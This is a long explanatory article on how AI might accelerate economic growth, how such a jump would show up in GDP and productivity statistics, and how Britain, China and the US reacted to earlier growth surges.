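# How governments, firms and the public might respond if AI visibly accelerated economic growth

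## What would a visible jump in growth from AI be?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the United States, it has been fairly steady for a century and a half. Some economists and many AI researchers think artificial intelligence could speed it up, perhaps a little and perhaps enormously. If the change were large enough to show clearly in official statistics, central banks, finance ministries, firms, workers and voters would all have to respond, and their responses would affect how AI developed. Nobody has yet established that such a jump has happened. Responses to one would depend a good deal on its size and source.

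Economists describe growth with a few statistics. Real gross domestic product (real GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for rising prices. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital, such as machines and buildings, do not explain. If a bakery doubles both its staff and its ovens and sells twice as many loaves, real GDP rises but neither kind of productivity changes. If it adds ovens but keeps the same staff, labour productivity rises but TFP does not, because the extra capital explains the gain. If it finds a way to bake more bread with the same staff and ovens, both labour productivity and TFP rise.

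Growth compounds, so rates that look close together lead to very different places.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Size of the economy after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 35 years | 1.2 |
| 4% | about 18 years | 1.5 |
| 10% | about 7 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | under 3 years | 13.8 |

A jump in growth could be modest, large or explosive. A modest jump adds one to two percentage points to annual growth, raising a 2% rate to between 3% and 4%. A large jump brings growth to about 10% a year, and an explosive jump brings it to 30% or more. The cut-offs for "modest" and "large" are this reference's own, but the 30% threshold has been used in earlier work. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive when the world's real output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Measuring from the previous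 peak excludes rapid growth that is only a recovery from a crash.

Even the modest jump is sizable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts average US growth from 1951 to 1973 at 4.06%. Faster population growth accounted for part of that.

The historical record gives some reason to doubt a bigger jump. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth per person has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. In slides on the same theme, Jones offers a more pessimistic reading, that perhaps those inventions kept growth from slowing down and AI is merely the next one. He still thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible.

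### How AI could raise growth

The most familiar route to faster growth is automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied seventy years of automation in US private business. In their account, a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve at the task faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year. Had firms automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. That figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti measured the spread of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. If automation actually went half as fast as they estimated, their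 minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Economists often estimate AI's future effect on growth by multiplying three numbers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of consultants, data analysts and managers working with AI, uses a 19.9% share of tasks that AI can take on, a 175.1% productivity gain on those tasks, and a 57% labour share of costs. Together they imply about 20% more output over ten years, or some 1.8 points a year, which would be near the top of the range for a modest jump. The calculation assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed. It also describes a rise in the *level* of output, so growth returns to its old rate once firms have collected the saving, unless something else keeps raising it.

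Growth might jump if firms could copy AI workers. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise, but a company with software able to do a whole job could run more copies by buying more computers. The copies would produce more output, and part of that output would pay for further copies. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, even with technology otherwise frozen, growth would pass 30% a year if one AI worker cost no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that the hardware needed to match the computation of one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, the condition holds once s reaches 0.2, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country. The weak point is the assumption that software could get as much useful work out of each computation as a brain does.

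The third route is research. Everybody can use a new idea at once, unlike a new machine. Jones (2023) argues in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the number of people worldwide who are searching for ideas. If AI systems could search too, the number of searchers would depend mostly on how many computers the world built, and much less on birth rates.

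Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (including AI workers), and β measures how strongly output responds to more machines when A is fixed. At β = 1, doubling K doubles output. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns, since good ideas get harder to find. On the estimate they use for the US economy, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. If β = 1, doubling both machines and research effort therefore multiplies output by about 2.5. The next doubling then takes a smaller share of output, so growth keeps speeding up, as it does at any β above 0.68.

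"Explosive Growth from AI Automation", by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, adds a simpler argument to those about copying AI workers and speeding up research. If AI took over a great many tasks within a few years, output would surge during those years even if growth later settled down. The paper then considers nine objections, including scarce land and energy, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, a preference for things made by humans, and the possibility that automation comes slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise these objections often don't estimate how much growth the obstacle would still allow. They take regulation more seriously, so the size of the jump depends partly on how people react to it, but they doubt that governments could hold AI back for long without lasting worldwide coordination. They put the odds of widespread automation followed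 by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against placing much confidence in that number.

### The tasks that stay slow

A building inspector who spends ten hours on each house, six writing the report and four on site, finishes four houses in a forty-hour week. If an AI system wrote the reports instantly, she would finish ten. No further improvement in report writing would get her past ten, because she would still spend four hours at each house. If writing had taken only one of the ten hours, instant reports would have raised her output from four houses a week to about four and a half.

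Economists call the slow tasks weak links or bottlenecks. How much they matter for a whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit total output. Jones and Tonetti show that if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

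Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. The paper also considers a much bolder case, in which AI performs all cognitive work, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by only 18%, though the formula gives closer to 19%. Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points a year to growth, and the boost would end after that.

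The result depends heavily on σ. The same automation raises output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. The formula also holds the output of all remaining tasks fixed, which amounts to assuming that the displaced office workers stay idle. The gain would be larger if they moved into care work, construction or laboratories.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, in research as well as production. They run this model, which they call preliminary, at two speeds. If machines improve as fast as they have in private business generally, growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.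 Even a small share of such tasks would prevent this. If AI could never do the last 5% of tasks, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people themselves improve.

The two camps agree on more than it seems. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Some of it is also about timing. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but thinks automation will come sooner. He therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he cites from the model. Past data can't show who is right about timing,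 because the computer industry is the fastest case of automation that Jones and Tonetti measured, and anyone who expects AI to automate work faster has no past record to calibrate on.

By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts that AI will keep improving fast but argues that bottlenecks, including organisational and political ones, will probably spread the gains over a few decades. Its author edits the journal that published Jones's essay.

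### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to growth over the coming decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, is near the bottom of that range. He expects AI to add a total of 0.71% to US productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Economists at the OECD, the rich countries' research organisation, estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, and the bank Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has modelled a scenario with growth of 18% a year. Shenk calls the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures 25-fold, but that compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate, and the difference is about 250-fold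 when both are yearly.

The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Acemoglu estimates the effect of the adoption he considers realistic in the near term. Korinek's scenario describes an economy that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of most human employees. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the divergence largely to the fact that AI researchers expect AGI and all but a few economists do not. Shenk breaks the dispute into three questions that data could eventually answer. Can AI learn tasks with no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class? Will licensing, liability law and inertia keep firms from using what AI can do? Will AI automate discovery, or only assist with it?

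Karger and colleagues tested the explanation from AGI directly and found little support for it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI professionals, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction). Every group's median forecast for US growth in the years to 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5% a year. The economists' 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers compared it with, but it would not be a jump in growth.

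The respondents also forecast growth in a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for growth under it was 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for the AI professionals. Compared with growth of 2.5%, growth of 3.5% would double output in 20 years instead of 28 and make the US economy a quarter larger in 2050. In the terms used here, the economists' median forecast for this scenario is a modest jump at the low end.

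The researchers conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The economists' written reasons fit the bottleneck argument: they cited the decades that electricity and personal computers took to spread, an ageing population, trade conflict, and shortages of energy and chips. They were also much less sure about the rapid scenario. The researchers pooled the economists' individual ranges for that scenario and found about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s.

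These results are uncertain because only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. Younger and European economists were over-represented, so the researchers had to reweight the economists' responses. The tail, where large and explosive jumps lie, also has little effect on a median. Still, the answers do not suggest that the profession expects 10% growth.

### Growth from investment and growth from productivity

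Official GDP growth can rise before AI has made anyone more productive. A data centre counts towards GDP in the year that a firm builds it, whether or not it is ever useful (imported chips do not count, since GDP covers only domestic production). Suppose that firms in a $30 trillion economy raise their yearly spending on data centres, excluding imports, from $300 billion to $600 billion. Other things equal, growth that year is one percentage point higher. This boost lasts only while spending keeps rising. If firms spend $600 billion again the next year, the contribution to growth is zero, and if they return to $300 billion, it is negative.

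Productivity-led growth, in which the same labour and capital produce more, may come much later. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, summarises earlier work on the productivity J-curve. A general-purpose technology can require firms to invest heavily in reorganising themselves, and statistics miss much of that investment at first, so measured gains appear only after a delay.

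People would have reason to react differently to growth from an AI investment boom and growth from higher productivity. An investment boom immediately competes for builders, electricity and credit, and it can end as soon as investors lose confidence. Households might notice the construction sites and the power bills years before any gain in income. Higher productivity means more output from existing workers and machines, which allows for better pay, larger profits or more tax revenue, but also lets some firms manage with fewer staff. The case for raising interest rates also differs between the two. An investment boom can lead to higher productivity if the new data centres prove useful enough. If they do not, growth falls back when construction stops, and any government that had budgeted for faster growth faces a shortfall.

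## How soon would people know that growth had jumped, and would they credit AI?

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a first estimate of GDP about four weeks after each quarter ends, then revises it as better data come in. Its first estimate for July to September 2026 put growth at 3.4% annualised, which is how much output would rise if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. On 25 November, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), BEA raised the figure to 4.3%, compared with 2.2% in the previous quarter. The quarter is weak evidence of a jump, even though a modest jump would produce growth of about 4% a year. US firms were spending heavily on AI at the time, but AI accounts for only part of the quarter's growth.

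### Where the 4.3% came from

An anonymous blog post, Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), reproduces BEA's breakdown of the quarter.

| Component | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | +2.78 |
| Business and housing investment | +2.10 |
| Inventories | +1.64 |
| Government | +0.97 |
| Exports | about −0.6 |
| Imports | about −2.6 |
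| Total | 4.3 |

BEA has no category for AI, so economists infer AI's share of growth from what firms bought. Business investment grew at an annualised 16.1% while housing investment fell by 3.4%, according to El Español's *EEUU revisa su PIB del tercer trimestre al alza, hasta el 1,1%* (2026), so business investment contributed roughly 2.2 percentage points to growth. Equipment, mainly computers, accounted for about half of that contribution, and software for about half a point. Some of this spending was unrelated to AI.

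The bigger complication is imports. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion on a data centre in Virginia, including $7.5 billion on chips and servers from Asia. BEA counts the full $10 billion as investment, then subtracts the $7.5 billion as imports, so the project adds $2.5 billion to GDP. The subtraction only removes foreign output that the investment figure had included, and doesn't mean that buying foreign chips makes Americans poorer.

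The 75% import share in that example is an estimate by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser. He thinks the AI boom is adding 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to US growth, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*. A measure of private demand that leaves out trade, inventories and government rose 5.8% in the third quarter, much faster than GDP, partly because it counts imported chips as investment without subtracting them as imports.

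Inventories are goods that firms have not yet sold. They add to growth only when firms build them up faster than in the previous quarter, so a boost this large rarely lasts. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) identified inventories as the big difference from the spring, based on the first estimate. Government spending also rebounded, with federal spending outside defence rising at an annualised 23% after falling by 12.7% in the previous quarter.

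Consumer spending made the largest contribution, and AI may also have boosted that spending. *2nd Quarter GDP Revised Higher Amid Robust Consumer Spending*, a wire report, links strong spending over the summer to an AI-driven rise in share prices and to households saving less. Tax refunds had also supported spending earlier in the year. The national accounts don't show how much of the spending was due to higher share prices.

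Commentators often express AI's role as a percentage of growth, but their figures vary widely. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by Furman that data centres and related investment produced roughly 90% of growth in the first half of 2025. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put AI-related spending at about 39% of growth in the first nine months of that year, according to ColoradoBiz. Such figures are easy to misread because imports are subtracted when calculating growth, so the positive shares add up to more than 100%. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, consumers account for 65% of growth, investment and inventories for 87%, and government for 23%, a total of 175%.

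### Why one strong quarter is not a jump

US growth has averaged 3.1% a year since 1947, by Econbrowser's calculation, so the 4.3% rate in the third quarter of 2026 is above normal. But quarterly growth varies widely. A chart of BEA data by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4.0% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) gives 4.4% for the third. So the US had a similarly strong quarter a year earlier, and growth nearly stopped in the quarter after that.

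Growth averaged 2.3% over the four quarters to September 2026, below the post-war norm. It may already be slowing again. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reports running estimates of 2.9% for the last quarter of the year.

Growth in the seven quarters from the start of 2025 had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 1.8 percentage points. Rounded to 2, that figure can be used to estimate how long a jump would take to detect. If the trend were 2%, chance alone would produce growth of 4.3% or more in about one quarter in eight, or once every two years.

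Suppose an analyst wants to know whether trend growth is still 2% or has risen to 4%. She averages growth over the quarters since the suspected jump and concludes that the trend has risen if the average is above 3%, the halfway point. Averaging n quarters shrinks the typical error from 2 points to 2/√n points, so her chance of being wrong falls as she waits. To tell 2% from 10%, she would do the same with a cut-off of 6%.

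| Quarters averaged | Chance of a wrong answer, 2% or 4% | Chance of a wrong answer, 2% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2% |
| 4 | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 8% | negligible |
| 11 | 5% | negligible |

An observer needs eleven quarters, or nearly three years, to tell 4% growth from 2% with a 5% chance of error. One quarter is enough to tell 10% growth from 2%.

These waits are probably too short, because the calculation treats each quarter as independent of the last, when in practice good and bad quarters tend to come in runs. If 30% of each quarter's deviation carried over to the next, the wait of eleven quarters would become about twenty. A single quarter can also be a poor guide to the trend after a slump. Few people saw a new trend when US output grew at an annualised rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the pandemic lockdowns.

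Revisions make the wait even longer. In September 2026, BEA raised its figure for second-quarter growth from 1.5% to 2.2% and its first-quarter figure to 2.5%, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*. Revisions can also lower the figure. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.5%, and the figure is now 0.2%. The 0.9-point revision to the third quarter of 2026 was nearly half the difference between 2% and 4% growth.

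### How much of the productivity record is due to AI?

Labour productivity, or output per hour, is a better indicator of AI's effect than GDP because it excludes growth that comes from people working more hours. The latest figures look encouraging at first sight. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that productivity grew at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). BEA has since revised GDP upwards, so the productivity estimate may rise too.

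Productivity rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, matching its average annual rate since 1947. The Nightly cites an early estimate of about 1.9% for 2025. BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) showed weaker growth in the first half of 2026, at 0.8% for the first quarter and 1.4% for the second, but BLS has since raised the second-quarter figure to 2.1%.

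Productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. That is an improvement only by comparison with 2007 to 2019, a poor period in which it grew by 1.5% a year. Much of the improvement came before firms had generative AI to use, which counts against AI as the cause. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects earlier causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

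Comparisons between industries suggest a slightly larger role for AI. Kansas City Fed (2026) found that industries that had adopted more AI also had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. Differences in adoption accounted for about 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries, but only about 3% of the variation in how much each industry contributed to the national pickup. An industry can use AI heavily and improve fast but be too small to affect the national total much. The comparison also can't show whether AI caused the faster growth, since fast-improving industries may be quicker to buy new tools.

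Total factor productivity (TFP), which strips out the effect of extra capital, offers weaker evidence of gains from AI. According to Axios, Ernie Tedeschi of the payments company Stripe calculated that output per hour had risen by 2.5% over a year, compared with 1.6% a year over the previous two decades, while TFP had barely changed. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that TFP had fallen in 2026, although he was speaking in July, before the upward revisions. If these calculations are right, workers are producing more mainly because they have more equipment.

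Furman takes a middle position in the same article. He guesses that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity rose by roughly 14% over that time, so AI would account for about one thirtieth of the gain. He expects AI to raise productivity growth from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, but rejects Silicon Valley's hopes of 10%.

### What GDP leaves out

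Flat TFP may mean that AI isn't doing much, or it could reflect the productivity J-curve, the delay before a new technology's gains show up in the statistics. A firm with 100 employees and $20 million of output might assign ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Sales fall to $18 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten employees are building a valuable system, but the national accounts don't count it as investment. Two years later the system is running and the same 100 people produce $24 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because the statistics never recorded what the system cost to build.

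Furman thinks some US firms are now in the initial dip, where they are paying many people to work out how to use AI but have seen few results so far. He thinks most firms have not seriously started, and perhaps 10% have already made large gains. The dip lowers measured growth only while uncounted investment is increasing. If that investment rose from nothing to 1% of national output over two years, measured growth would be about half a percentage point lower each year, which could hide part of a modest jump but not a large one.

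Statisticians also have to decide how much better AI products have become, because measuring real GDP requires separating higher prices from higher quality. If a software company adds an AI assistant and raises its subscription from $20 to $25, statisticians can treat the extra $5 as inflation, which leaves real output unchanged, or as payment for a better product, which raises it by 25%. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen and that AI features may be partly why.

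Decisions like this already affect the headline figures. When BEA revised real third-quarter growth up by 0.9 points, it raised growth in current dollars by 0.6 points. The other 0.3 points came from a lower estimate of inflation, and Freedom Bunker points out that BEA's new source data included a price index for software.

The adjustment could be much larger for AI services themselves. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If households and foreign customers doubled their spending on American AI services from $100 billion to $200 billion while the price of an answer of given quality fell by two thirds, they would get six times as many answers. In a $30 trillion economy, this would add about 1.1 percentage points to growth if statisticians adjusted fully for the fall in price, but only 0.3 if they recorded no price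 change. Full adjustment may be too generous, since six times as many answers are unlikely to be six times as useful.

The problem is smaller where firms buy AI to make something else, because GDP counts only the final product. If a law firm's AI tools improve and statisticians fail to notice, they credit the law firm with the software company's gain, but this doesn't affect the national total. The total is wrong when AI replaces something people used to pay for. If a couple write their wills with a chatbot instead of hiring a solicitor, GDP may fall even though they got what they wanted.

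### Growth that nobody felt

GDP can also grow much faster than people's incomes, and Ireland is the standard example. In July 2016, its Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by about 26% in 2015, up from an earlier estimate of just under 8%. The economist Paul Krugman called the figures "leprechaun economics". A few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property onto the books of their Irish subsidiaries, so profits from goods made and sold elsewhere began to count as Irish output. Aircraft-leasing firms had also moved assets to Ireland. Employment grew by only 2% to 3% that year.

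The Central Statistics Office responded in 2017 with a new statistic, modified gross national income, or GNI*. It is the income of Irish residents and companies, minus the profits of foreign-run companies that had moved only their headquarters to Ireland, and minus the depreciation of leased aircraft and imported intellectual property. For 2016, GNI* was about €189 billion, roughly 30% below GDP.

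A trained AI model is intellectual property, and a company can move the rights to it much more easily than it can move a factory. A small country that hosted the model's legal owner could report very fast growth while its residents noticed no change. Countries where people used the model at work might record only higher spending on imported services. World GDP would be a more reliable measure, since moving profits between countries does not change the total.

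### Which jumps would settle the argument?

In a country as large as the United States, a jump to 10% growth would be hard to dispute within a year, and explosive growth of 30% would be clear even sooner. Four quarters of 10% growth would almost rule out chance, and they would raise output well above any earlier peak, so recovery from a slump could not explain the growth. An investment boom could not explain it either. If three quarters of data-centre spending goes on imports, firms would have to raise that spending by $9.6 trillion in a single year, about a third of US GDP, to lift growth from 2% to 10%. Most people would probably credit AI, especially if the industries using it most had grown fastest.

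A jump from 2% to 4% would take at least three years to show clearly, and perhaps five. People would take longer to agree on the cause, because investment, government spending and share prices can together push growth that high for a while, as they did in the third quarter of 2026. Economists could rule out a temporary boom only once investment had stopped rising and growth had stayed high. Federal Reserve researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) say that the start of a long period of high growth is "usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight."

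For a rise from 2% to 3%, the smallest jump that counts as modest here, the same calculation gives 44 quarters, or eleven years. Productivity figures and studies of individual firms might shorten the wait, but central banks and finance ministries would still have to set interest rates and budgets for years without knowing whether the faster growth was real.

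## How have societies reacted to earlier jumps in growth?

No country has yet had a jump in growth from AI, but several have had jumps from other causes. Britain's Industrial Revolution, China's reforms after 1978, the American computer boom of the 1990s and Guyana's oil boom all changed how fast people could expect to get richer. Output per worker in Britain grew by less than 1% a year at first, while Guyana's economy tripled in three years. None of the four combined rapid growth with machines that could replace most human labour. Britain's machines replaced workers in some trades, but its economy grew slowly, and the fast growth in China and Guyana had little to do with replacing workers.

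### Britain, about 1780 to 1850

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compares what British workers produced with what they earned in *Engels’ pause*. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, or about 0.6% a year, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions were spreading, real wages did not rise. Allen names the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book, when the pause was already ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

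Owners of capital gained most during the pause. Suppose a worker in 1780 produced goods worth £1 and was paid 60p. By 1840 he would have produced £1.46 and been paid 67p, so his share would have fallen from 60% to 46%. Allen estimates a smaller fall in labour's share, from about 60% to about 50%, and a rise in capital's share from 20% to over 40%. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

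Allen argues that the new techniques needed a lot of capital. A spinner could make far more thread with a machine, but only if somebody paid for the machine and the mill around it. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high returns, much of which they reinvested. By the middle of the century, they had built up enough capital that wages began to rise along with output.

Some historians doubt that there was a pause in wage growth. Gregory Clark estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen does, which would make workers the winners, though Allen finds neither estimate convincing. Other historians blame poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars, which raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which kept them high until 1846 by restricting grain imports. Allen suspects that these events were incidental, because he can reproduce the stagnation in a model without them.

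Workers in the affected trades reacted long before wages recovered. In 1811, knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing the stocking frames of employers who cut pay or used untrained workers to make cheap stockings. They claimed to follow a mythical "General Ludd", and the Luddite attacks soon spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire, whose jobs new machines threatened more directly. The government sent about 12,000 troops. In March 1812, a year after the first attacks, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813, 17 men were hanged after trials before a special court at York, some of them for murdering a mill owner. Parliament also sided with employers by repealing old restrictions on machinery in the wool trade in 1809 and abolishing compulsory apprenticeships in 1814.

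The "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832 were larger, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing (beating grain out of its husks), and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers and a series of farm surveys for threshing machines, then compared the locations of the machines and the riots across 9,674 parishes. A parish with a machine had a 26.1% chance of a riot, compared with 13.6% for a parish without one.

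That gap could be misleading, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest, or bought them where something else was already causing it. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, which English farmers seldom grew on heavy clay. Parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. The clay parishes had been no calmer before 1830 and spent about as much on poor relief, yet they had far fewer Swing riots, which is hard to explain unless the machines contributed to the unrest.

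The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The soil comparison implies about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines on record would have caused 3,900 riots, more than took place.

Labourers were less likely to riot over machines if they had somewhere else to go. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller samples.

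The army put down the riots, and judges passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government later commuted. The riots may still have slowed the adoption of machines. An abstract of the 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that rioted. That claim deserves some caution because the main text of the 2020 article does not repeat it.

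Protection for workers took much longer than protection for machines. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and mills soon employed large numbers of children. Parliament limited the hours of some of them in 1802 and 1819 but left enforcement to local magistrates, who did little. Campaigners then forced Parliament to do more. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a land agent, published a letter comparing child labour in Yorkshire mills to slavery, and in 1832 a parliamentary committee heard workers describe beatings and injuries. The Factory Act of 1833, passed 62 years after Arkwright's mill opened, banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those aged nine to twelve to nine hours a day, and provided four paid inspectors to enforce the rules.

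Britain's pause in wage growth is a better guide to AI than the recovery that followed. In Allen's account, wages recovered because owners still needed people to work with the new capital. AI systems able to do whole jobs would be capital that competes with workers, so owners could keep investing without ever bidding wages up. People might still do well in tasks AI could not perform, but the British record doesn't show that they would.

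### China after 1978

China's leaders began to loosen central planning in December 1978. They let farmers sell part of their crops, then gradually allowed private firms and foreign investment. According to official figures, the economy grew nearly 10% a year for the next three decades, which would make it about 17 times larger. Some economists think the true rate was one or two percentage points lower, but even at 8% a year the economy would have grown tenfold.

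Most Chinese people gained, and much sooner than British workers had. Close to 800 million people escaped extreme poverty over four decades. But the gains were very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it, rose from about 0.3 in the early 1980s to 0.49 in 2008. State firms also laid off tens of millions of workers in the late 1990s.

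People in China protested even as incomes rose. Inflation of nearly 19%, anger at corrupt officials and demands for political freedom contributed to the protests of 1989, which the army crushed. The police counted about 8,700 "mass incidents", such as strikes, riots and land disputes, in 1993 and about 74,000 in 2004.

China's boom had lasted more than twenty years before the government got serious about workplace safety. Coal powered the boom, and by the official count 6,995 coal miners died in 2002 alone. Local officials had reasons to ignore unsafe mines, because the central government promoted officials who delivered growth, and some had invested in the mines themselves. A national Work Safety Law took effect in November 2002, but several widely reported disasters followed, including a gas explosion at the Sunjiawan mine in 2005 that killed 214 people. From 2004 the central government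 set each province a limit on accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded it risked losing promotion. The government also closed thousands of small mines. By 2014, recorded deaths in coal mines had fallen below 1,000 a year.

Some of that improvement may not have been real. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that an implausible number of provinces reported deaths just under their ceilings. But they also found that deaths fell more in provinces that passed the incentives down to city officials, which suggests that the policy did save lives.

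China took even longer to act on air pollution. It had a trial environmental law from 1979, but local governments rarely enforced it against firms that paid their taxes. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles, and residents could see that the air was much worse than official reports implied. After an extreme smog in January 2013, the government published its own readings for dozens of cities, set binding targets, and soon declared a "war on pollution". It also introduced automatic monitors to replace readings that local officials could tamper with. Researchers led by Michael Greenstone found that a city's reported levels of larger particles jumped by 35% as soon as its monitors became automatic.

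China's government acted on unsafe mines and smog when the harm had become too obvious to deny, and it got results by changing what it rewarded officials for. The country had also grown richer, which helped because it could afford safer mines and cleaner power stations.

China is the best evidence that a society can absorb growth of 10% a year for a long time. But much of that growth came from moving people off farms and into factories, which raised the demand for workers. A country at the front of an AI boom also couldn't copy other countries' rules, as China could when it was catching up with richer countries that had already learned how coal dust and smog harm people.

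### The United States, 1995 to 2004

US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004. GDP grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000. Much of the change came from better computers and from firms in retailing and other industries learning how to use them. The jump was modest and faded after about a decade.

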